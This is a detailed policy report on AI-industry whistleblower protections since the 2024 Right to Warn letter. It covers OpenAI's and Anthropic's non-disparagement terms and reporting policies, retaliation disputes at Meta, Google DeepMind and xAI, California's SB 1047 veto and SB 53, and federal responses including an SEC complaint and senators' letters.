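OpenAI responded to the Right to Warn letter within hours but didn't say whether it accepted any of the four principles. It said it was proud of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" for such a significant technology. It also said staff could already raise concerns through an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee run by board members and company safety leaders. Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) includes the full statement.

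The signers had complained that employees could voice concerns only to the companies that might be ignoring them. OpenAI replied by listing two more channels, both internal. One was a new committee that included Altman, according to AFP's *OpenAI insiders blast lack of AI transparency* (2024), so an employee who used it to complain that he was moving too fast would have been complaining partly to him.

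OpenAI addressed the signers' argument more directly when it discussed confidentiality. It told Android Authority that open discussion must not endanger the security of its technology, because "bad actors" might misuse what they learned and the United States might lose its lead in AI. Achiam made much the same objection to the fourth principle. The objection is fair against disclosures to the press, but weaker against disclosures to the independent expert body in the second principle, since that body could keep what it received confidential.

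Google declined to comment on the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz said he preferred to OpenAI's answer. In August Google also declined to give The Markup its view of the whistleblower protections in SB 1047. Meta, Microsoft and Google had all written to lawmakers at length about the bill but barely mentioned those protections. The companies may have cared more about them than their public responses suggest. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

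By the time Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom on 22 August, OpenAI had already responded to several of their complaints, including those about the exit papers and Aschenbrenner's firing. Earlier that month, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois had also defended its treatment of whistleblowers, saying in a statement to The Markup that company policy protected the right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency." The policy she described protected reports to officials but not disclosures to the public, and OpenAI has largely kept to that position since.

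### What changed in the exit agreements

Altman and other executives took questions from staff about the exit contract on 22 May 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent a memo to its former employees and shared it with current ones. CNBC saw the memo, and its report, carried by NBC Los Angeles, shows what changed and for whom:

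- People who had already left kept their vested units whether or not they had signed the exit papers. OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" them.
- OpenAI would not enforce the non-disparagement terms that former employees had signed, or the non-solicitation terms (usually a promise not to poach colleagues or customers).
- People leaving in future would no longer find a non-disparagement clause in the standard paperwork.
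- Former employees stayed bound if their non-disparagement agreement was *mutual*, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

The exception for mutual agreements explains why accounts of the change differ. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of former employees, but on 4 June a spokesperson told Android Authority that it had released all of them. OpenAI chose to make the exception, since it could have released people with mutual agreements while still keeping its own promise not to disparage them.

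A promise not to cancel units also doesn't rule out excluding critics from tender offers, which Saunders still worried about in June.

OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements. In late 2025 it said that their clauses "could impact some forms of public disclosure" but did not restrict reports inside the company or to regulators. It also said that it still had non-disparagement terms where they were mutual.

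In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that his company had also put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity. It had decided that the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June, three days before the letter.

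McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so. He then said he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential ones. Anthropic, like OpenAI, would keep honouring mutual agreements. It also said it would not enforce the old terms against employees who raised safety concerns, according to AIWI.

### How far had each company adopted the four principles?

In October 2024, OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. That version was three pages long, and the current one, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January 2026, is thirteen. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and safeguarding powerful models. AIWI called this a partial policy because it was unclear how Anthropic handled other kinds of complaint.

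Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies on raising concerns by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had campaigned in 2025 for companies to publish these policies, and one of the companies, which The Information does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

The best evidence on the unpublished policies is *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered it. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not. The answers are self-reported, so they show what each company is willing to claim. The table combines them with what the companies have published.

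| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism | Mostly, but keeps mutual agreements | Mostly, but keeps mutual agreements | Unclear, as some clauses limit public disclosure | No sign of it, and it enforced such a ban in 2025 | Did not answer |
| 2. Verifiably anonymous route to outside bodies | Partly: its own hotline, and freedom to go to the authorities | Partly: anonymous reporting with technical protection | Partly: anonymous reporting with technical protection | Its own hotline | Anonymous reports allowed, with no technical protection specified |
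| 3. Culture of open criticism | Promises to protect internal debate | Claims to protect disclosure outside the company | Makes the same claim, but faces a tribunal case | General rule against retaliation | Faces a lawsuit |
| 4. No retaliation for going public as a last resort | Only where EU law requires it | Claimed in the survey | Claimed in the survey | No commitment known | No, protects reports to regulators only |

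None of the five has publicly adopted all four. Google's answers are the hardest to interpret. It told the institute that its whistleblowing policy was public, but it pointed to its code of conduct and also mentioned several internal policies. In *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the institute concluded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy, but Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, praised Google for its openness on the subject, according to Fortune.

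### A company hotline and the route the signers wanted

OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, takes spoken and written reports and lets the company write back to a person whose name it doesn't know. Suppose that the engineer from the earlier example, who knows that a new model with weak safeguards can plan cyberattacks, works at OpenAI in San Francisco. Under the 2026 policy her report would go roughly like this:

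1. She files it anonymously. OpenAI's Compliance team runs the line, and the company promises that it cannot get at metadata that would identify her.
2. Compliance decides how to treat it. Weak safeguards are on OpenAI's list of examples of an "AI Safety Concern", which leads to a review and not to a formal investigation.
3. Compliance and in-house or other experts ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it was a business decision that the proper people had made, and stop there.
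4. Otherwise Compliance may pass the concern to senior managers, an internal safety group or a committee of the board.
5. Compliance tells her when the review is over.

The signers wanted a different process at almost every step. Saunders's version would send the report straight to the whole board and to outsiders, whereas OpenAI's board hears about it only if Compliance thinks it should. The signers also asked for anonymity that employees could verify, but the engineer has to trust what OpenAI says about the metadata. If only six people know about the test, the contents of her report may still identify her.

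She might also wait a long time for a reply, and the launch is three weeks away. AIWI credited OpenAI with new deadlines of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give an update. But OpenAI put both in the policy's section on misconduct and set no deadline in the section on AI safety concerns.

OpenAI tells staff that they may go to an outside authority at any time without warning the company, so they need not rely on the hotline. It specifically mentions California's attorney general and reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues". This is an improvement on June 2024, although California had since passed a law protecting some of those reports. OpenAI still has not named the kind of independent expert organisation the signers wanted. It told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report to an independent third party, but the only outside bodies named in its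 2026 policy are public authorities. AIWI has built something closer to the signers' request, a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

### Going to the public

The institute asked whether companies explicitly protect staff who take concerns to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the strongest answer, "broadly protected".

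OpenAI's policy doesn't support that answer. The note OpenAI added to its reply mentions only government agencies. Its 2026 policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, so a colleague who learned that the engineer had called a reporter would be expected to report her.

The exception is in an appendix for the European Union, where OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect a person who goes to the media after an internal or official report has produced no proper action in time, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. This is very close to the fourth principle, and it includes the exception for emergencies that the June signers left out. An engineer in Dublin who believed that the model broke EU law might therefore be able to call a reporter before the launch, while the policy would give a colleague in San Francisco with the same facts no such protection.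 OpenAI presents these terms as legal requirements, so they show that a company can accept something like the fourth principle when a government requires it.

Google's answers conflict in a similar way, because it also told the institute that some of its contract clauses limit public disclosure. But it claimed the most generous timetable, with a final outcome within 90 days and a right to take the matter to regulators or other outsiders if the company misses a deadline. Anthropic's answers are more consistent, since it said its agreements contain no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. However, an employee can't rely on a survey answer in court, and AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no enforceable rights either, because American technology companies' standard contracts let them dismiss staff at will.

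### What independent reviewers made of it

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy, and found that the 2026 version wholly or partly met eight of them. It called the new version the most comprehensive policy published by any frontier AI company. But it found no appeals process, no clear independence from management and no plan to report on how well the system works. AIWI had discussed its findings with OpenAI's leaders beforehand, and OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy by then.

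In the governance part of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The two rankings are compatible because the institute graded more than the text of a whistleblowing policy.

Neither review can show whether the channels work, because none of the six companies that AIWI rates in *AI Companies* publishes outcomes, such as how many reports it received or how many of the people who made them later left. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, and one person surveyed expected subtle consequences for using it rather than outright dismissal. People who speak to a whistleblower organisation may be warier than their colleagues, but subtle retaliation would be hard for any reviewer to detect.

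### Retaliation claims since 2024

In *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the Future of Life Institute found no new public cases of retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic between its summer 2025 index and November 2025. Three disputes involve the other companies.

Meta has held Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, to a non-disparagement agreement. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order not to disparage the company. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it. The dispute isn't about AI risk, but it shows how Meta uses such agreements. Under the first principle, companies would not use them against anyone who criticises them about risk.

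At Google DeepMind, an unnamed engineer questioned the company's work for Israel's Ministry of Defence on internal forums, by email and with flyers. The engineer also helped organise a petition to restore Google's ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance, which several hundred colleagues signed. Google dismissed the engineer in October 2025. According to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), the engineer has brought a claim in an English employment tribunal for unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief and mistreatment as a whistleblower. Foxglove is supporting the claim and quotes no reply from Google, so its account may leave out other reasons for the dismissal. If Google did fire the engineer for the flyers, that seems hard to reconcile with the open criticism that the open-letter signers had in mind.

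The xAI case is the closest to the subject of the letters. Devin Kim, an early engineer who rose to lead the team building tools for *post-training* (the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves), sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim says he repeatedly warned that releasing the Grok chatbot without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, promote discrimination and help to spread weapons of mass destruction. He also alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" and fired him in mid-September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his safety findings to the team.

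Kim claims that Ba was defying Elon Musk's instructions, and that Musk had to step in when Ba tried to avoid an audit required by EU rules. He does not accuse Musk of ignoring safety. If he is right, he was defending the company's stated policy against his manager, and a reporting channel that bypassed the manager might have helped him. Two months after he lost his job, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy covered only violations of law and named no specific form of retaliation.

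That limit may also matter in court. California's new protections for people who report catastrophic AI risks were not yet in force when Ba dismissed him, so his complaints about discrimination and EU rules may carry more legal weight than his warning about weapons. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented on the lawsuit when Financial Express reported it. By then, Ba had left xAI for the University of Toronto.

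## How did California's legislature and governor respond?

Within two weeks of the Right to Warn letter, a California Assembly committee quoted it at length and agreed to widen SB 1047's whistleblower clause. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which contains a narrower version of the clause. The documents show that the employees had some influence, but less than the companies that opposed both bills.

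### The committee that quoted the letter

The Assembly's privacy committee considered SB 1047 on 18 June 2024. The staff analysis for that hearing, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), opens with three paragraphs of the letter, on the benefits of AI, its risks and the companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight. The staff repeated the signers' phrase about companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know, and wrote that the bill "seeks to strengthen those obligations". They quoted the line about human extinction again in their summary of the bill.

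They misdated the letter to 2 June and credited it to OpenAI staff alone. They said little about what the signers wanted, beyond "various principles of openness and transparency". They used the letter mainly to argue for regulating AI developers. The signers had complained that companies avoid effective oversight, but had not asked for regulation.

The whistleblower clause is older than the letter. Wiener told the hearing that the protections had been there "since the very beginning", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). But at that point an employee could report only to the attorney general, and only with reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's rules. The bill already banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the clause covered a good deal,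 but not dangers outside those rules.

Wiener had agreed to expand the protections with the Assembly's judiciary committee, and the analysis lists this among his commitments without giving a reason. The reason comes from Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, and her remark to The Markup about muzzled insiders. By the time the bill passed, the clause had grown considerably:

| | SB 1047 on 18 June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
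|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they could report | A breach of the bill | A breach, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law | A breach of the law's disclosure rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
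| To whom | Attorney general | Attorney general or labor commissioner | Attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| Anonymous channel inside the company | None in the committee's summary | Yes, with monthly updates | Yes, with monthly updates, but only at the largest developers |
| What the attorney general could publish | A complaint or a summary of it | A complaint or a summary of it | Yearly anonymised totals |

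The most important change between June and August was the protection for reporting a danger that broke no law, which closed the gap the June signers had complained about. Some influence is well documented, since committee staff had read the letter, the chair named insiders' complaints as her reason, and the text then moved in the direction the signers wanted. It is harder to separate the letter's influence from that of the Vox stories about OpenAI's exit papers, which had come out a few weeks earlier and described the restrictions on speaking out in far more detail.

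The votes show little about the letter's influence. The Senate had already approved SB 1047 by 32 to 1 two weeks before the letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then passed it by 8 to 0, with three members not voting (*Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2024). The judiciary committee passed it by 9 to 1 on 2 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but the bill tracker *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

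Opposition grew over the summer, as companies lobbied hard and employees spoke out. No legislator seems to have credited the August letter with changing a vote. The September statement came too late to affect the vote in either chamber.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to its threshold, which was based on a model's training cost and computing power. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also wrote that the bill ignored how people used a system, for example whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

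If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to regulate more of them, but it isn't obviously a reason to leave large ones alone. The governor's stronger point was that a fixed threshold would go out of date, which had also worried the privacy committee. Its staff thought that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power might one day be able to cause critical harm, and that models above the threshold might prove harmless. So the committee wanted officials to be able to revise the computing threshold from 2027, although only the legislature could change the $100 million floor. A dangerous model that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law until legislators acted.

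His point about use fits some risks better than others. If a company uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the risk depends on that use. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it for homework, and SB 1047 was about risks of this kind.

Newsom also insisted that any solution be informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but he seems to have meant evidence about which dangerous abilities models were gaining and how quickly. This was a fair criticism of the September signers, who had offered no evidence for their warning. But much of the evidence was inside the companies, and SB 1047 would have made them test their models and publish some of what they found. Protecting whistleblowers also doesn't depend on a forecast, because an official can check a report of a dangerous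 model when it arrives.

In 2025 the Assembly committee reprinted long extracts from Newsom's veto message, and in those he does not mention the employees, their letters or the whistleblower clause. He did take a side in one of their disputes with OpenAI. OpenAI, which wanted the veto, had mainly argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Newsom disagreed with people who thought California had no role there, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Saunders and Kokotajlo had argued much the same.

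Newsom's position had changed little since before the letters. At an event in May 2024, he warned legislators not to "over regulate" or "chase a shiny object", but said California had "an obligation to lead", The Markup reported. In his veto message, he again supported regulation in principle but objected to this bill.

The veto also blocked the whistleblower clause, because a California governor can strike out individual spending items but must otherwise accept or reject a bill whole. Overriding the veto would have taken two thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won at most 49. Employees had only what National Law Review called a "patchwork" of federal and state laws, under which their protection depended on their employer and the state they worked in.

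### The working group

Newsom then asked a group of experts for the analysis he had found missing. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names the group's leaders as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it summed up as "trust, but verify".

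Part of the report reads like a longer version of the June Right to Warn letter. The experts wrote that frontier AI companies "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks", which was also the letter's starting point, and that policymakers and outside experts needed access to this information. They compared the situation with that of the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking causes cancer.

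The experts also found the same gap in the law, noting that whistleblower protections in many fields cover only reports of lawbreaking. A company that released a model without following its own safety policy might create a risk without breaking any law, a situation that resembles Kokotajlo's account of the GPT-4 test in India. The experts suggested that policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports made in good faith.

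The experts may not have taken the idea from the signers. The passage, which the privacy committee quoted the following September, cites a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions as its basis. Anyone who read those laws with AI companies in mind would probably have noticed the problem. The experts' agreement with the signers makes the complaint more credible, since a group the governor had chosen reached the same conclusion in a different way.

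### How SB 53 took shape

Wiener tried again with SB 53 before the working group had finished its report. When the Senate considered the bill in the first half of 2025, it mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. In its analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the need to protect experts who "come forward to warn of such risks is clear". The sentence names nobody, but the 2024 signers are the obvious examples. After the working group finished, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

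In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described the bill as also protecting outside organisations that a developer hired to assess catastrophic risk, along with their staff. This matters because companies rely on outside testers for some of their safety checks, and a tester who finds a dangerous capability may know as much about it as any employee.

That protection had been removed by the time the committee met again on 11 September. The staff analysis for that hearing, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Industry opposition is the clearest documented influence on the section. The result was also closer to what Anthropic had asked for in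 2024 on contractors and reporting deadlines.

Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted the whistleblower section changed further. They argued that existing law already covered AI and that its focus on illegal acts set a clear standard. They said "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test for research, where experts often disagree about what is risky. This objection has some merit, because a company and a member of its safety team can honestly disagree about how dangerous a test result is. But in the same letter, the groups cited federal protection for reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety" as evidence that existing law was good enough, which seems inconsistent with calling nearly the same phrase too subjective in SB 53.

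### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a similar framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the European code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing models. Lehane did not name SB 53 or mention whistleblowers.

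So OpenAI was proposing a rule it expected to meet already. Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies can run tests that a state can't, because some tests require access to secret information. He also warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. Kwon had made a similar case to Wiener a year earlier.

If the "state requirements" in the proposal included the whistleblower section, a company could have met its duties to its staff by letting the government test its models. Lehane didn't say whether he meant to include that section. He described the federal agreement as covering evaluations of models' national security capabilities, which wouldn't help an engineer whose manager is ignoring the results.

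The final bill included a much more limited version of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance as meeting the state's standard if they are at least as strict. A company cannot qualify just by signing a voluntary code. Legislators may have been responding to OpenAI or preparing for a possible federal law, and the dates fit both explanations.

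### What an employee can do under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law therefore still relies on size, and the trade groups pointed out that the working group had cautioned against using a developer's size this way. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less of companies, which suggests that the earlier bill's strictness troubled Newsom at least as much as its threshold did.

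The whistleblower section works as follows for the engineer in the earlier example, whose company is about to release a model that can carry out cyberattacks and has misdescribed its test results:

1. She checks whether she is a *covered employee*, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If she ran the test, she almost certainly is. If she works on the billing system and heard about the test over lunch, she probably isn't.
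2. She needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*, roughly a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The second is that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules, which ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
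3. She can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She does not have to try the company first.
4. If her company is one of the largest developers, it must also give her an anonymous way to report internally and send her monthly updates on what it is doing about the report.
5. If the company punishes her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

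The second step depends on the type of danger and the model's role in it. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The bill's July wording had included models that "assist in a cyberattack". If the engineer's test showed that the model could attack a power grid by itself, she has a strong case that the danger counts. If it showed that a human hacker could do so with the model's help, the danger may not count, however many people it threatened. But for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, expert-level help to a human is enough.

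She might still be able to report the company's false account of the test. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk depends on the same definition, but the law also bars a large developer from misleading people about whether it is following its published safety plan.

An older state law partly makes up for SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee, because it protects employees in general when they report lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety plans, so a developer that breaks its plan now breaks the law. A billing employee who learns that the company skipped a test it had promised to run can probably rely on the older law. She has much less protection if the company followed a weak plan and the model is dangerous anyway, which was the situation the June signers had worried about most.

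### What the four principles ask for and SB 53 leaves out

Of the letter's principles, SB 53 does the most for the second, on anonymous reporting. It gives employees an anonymous reporting channel and protection when they report to regulators. It doesn't provide the independent expert body the signers wanted or require that employees be able to verify their anonymity. The company must share reports with its directors at least once a quarter, so directors might not see a concern about a launch three weeks away until after the launch.

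The other three principles concern speaking in public, and SB 53 does almost nothing to advance them. A company may not use a contract to block a protected report to the attorney general, but it may still ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it. An employee who publishes a critical blog post or calls a reporter has no protection under the section, even if she has told the attorney general and heard nothing for a year.

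The public may also learn less than it would have under SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general publish complaints. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summary will not identify the company. This protects the people who report and helps protect trade secrets. But if an engineer isn't free to go to the press, it also means that a worried official can't simply publish her report instead.

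California had a model for going further in the Silenced No More Act, an earlier state law that, according to The Markup, lets workers talk about harassment and discrimination even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. A similar rule for AI risk would have been harder to write, because employees' accounts could include dangerous information, such as instructions for a cyberattack, which accounts of harassment rarely do. But legislators could at least have let employees give their opinions in public without letting them release test results, which was all the first principle asked for.

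Some of the people who inspired these protections might not qualify for them. Eight of the thirteen June signers had already left their companies. SB 53 describes a covered employee as someone responsible for safety work, but does not make clear whether that includes people who used to do that work.

### Use of the law so far

The section took effect on 1 January 2026, and by late that year there seems to have been no public lawsuit or enforcement action under it. Outsiders can't tell whether employees have filed many reports or none until the attorney general publishes the first summary of them, which is not due until 1 January 2027. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI does not test the section, because he lost his job before it applied.

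The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to publish its safety plan, report an incident or follow its own plan. The committee's analysis doesn't list retaliation among these violations, so an employee fired in retaliation will probably have to bring the case herself. The court can order the company to pay her legal costs only if she wins.

SB 53 may already have changed what companies tell their staff. OpenAI's revised policy on raising concerns, which lists California's attorney general as a place to report, is dated eleven days after the section took effect. The policy sets no deadline for answering an AI safety concern, but the law now requires monthly updates on any concern that meets its test.

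## How did Congress and other governments respond?

Members of Congress took up the employees' complaints within weeks of the Right to Warn letter. They wrote to OpenAI three times in the summer of 2024, and in May 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Congress had not passed it by early November 2026.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

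On 1 July 2024 the whistleblower attorney Stephen Kohn wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on behalf of "one or more" anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, who had filed a formal complaint and wanted an investigation. Kohn had earlier doubted that the gap in state law was as wide as the June signers claimed. The Washington Post obtained his letter from a congressional source and reported it on 13 July. The complaint remains confidential.

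The SEC has no power over AI safety. But one of its rules forbids companies to impede people who want to tell it about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. Kohn's firm listed four violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
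- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves broke securities rules.
- Employees had to give up the awards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

The second allegation goes further than the June letter, whose signers had complained that they could raise concerns only with their own companies. They hadn't described a clause requiring employees to get OpenAI's permission before reporting the company. OpenAI first responded that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process, but this did not address the clause.

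Kohn wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, make the company tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for every improper agreement. He argued that OpenAI should pay even if it had already fixed its contracts. He cited as precedent the SEC's 2015 case against the contractor KBR, which the agency sanctioned even though KBR had agreed to change its wording.

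The SEC doesn't seem to have announced any action against OpenAI since then. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so this doesn't prove that it found nothing. Any penalty now might be small. The agency recently accepted a $148,000 penalty from the shoe retailer Foot Locker for breaking the same rule, much less than many companies had paid in earlier years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). It gave Foot Locker credit for acting promptly once SEC staff contacted it, and OpenAI could ask for similar credit.

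The rule would also do little for most of the people the June signers had in mind. An engineer who thinks a new model could plan cyberattacks has nothing to report to the SEC unless she can argue that the company also misled its investors. KKC did not mention the Right to Warn letter when it announced the complaint, and it is not publicly known whether any of its clients had signed it.

### Three letters to OpenAI

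Over the next month, eight members of Congress wrote to Altman. They could not compel him to answer because they wrote as individual members, without a committee subpoena.

| Who wrote, and when | Answers due | Main subjects | Use of the Right to Warn letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz and four other senators, 22 July 2024 | 13 August | Safety spending, limits on criticism, outside testing | Not named, but they cite the New York Times report about it |
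| Grassley, 1 August | 15 August | Employment agreements and reports to federal authorities | Cited by date and title |
| Warren and Trahan, 8 August | 22 August | The internal hotline, skipped safety reviews, Altman's investments | Mentioned, with a quotation that isn't in it |

In July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and his colleagues sent OpenAI a letter with twelve questions. They asked whether the company would give up the power to exclude critics from tender offers, which the first principle of the June letter would also have ruled out. They noted that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers required strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same rules itself.

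Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July, almost two weeks early. He said the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI had originally made that promise to the Superalignment team, which it dissolved in May. "Safety-related research" is a much looser category, which made the promise easier to keep and harder for outsiders to check.

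Kwon also repeated that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. The company's public statements left out this exception. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees", according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had also voided its right to cancel vested equity. That did not answer the senators' question about tender offers.

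The senators' letter also drew on a Post report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date. An OpenAI representative had said the company "squeezed" the tests into a week. OpenAI replied that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the model's risks, but that claim doesn't show how much time the testers had.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, asked only three questions, which were harder to answer with general assurances. Grassley (2024) requested copies of any revised agreements and details of every SEC investigation of OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many times employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. The last answer would have shown whether OpenAI had used the consent clause that Kohn described.

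Grassley's staff had already asked OpenAI for records in July, and his spokesperson said the company had not provided them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply to his questions. When his office promoted his whistleblower bill the following year, it still referred to the "alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs", so he may never have received documents that settled the matter.

Grassley summarised the June letter as demanding that companies exempt employees from their non-disclosure agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public. His summary is too broad, because the signers wanted employees to use an adequate internal process first if one existed.

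Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, described the letter less accurately. They dated it to July and quoted its signers as having "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", which comes from the New York Times report, not from the letter.

Warren and Trahan asked the best questions about whistleblowing. Kwon had told the Schatz group that OpenAI introduced its anonymous Integrity Line in March 2024, three months before the Right to Warn letter. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone for using it. The employee handbook promised that staff could go to the authorities, and they also asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would govern if the two conflicted. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply to them either.

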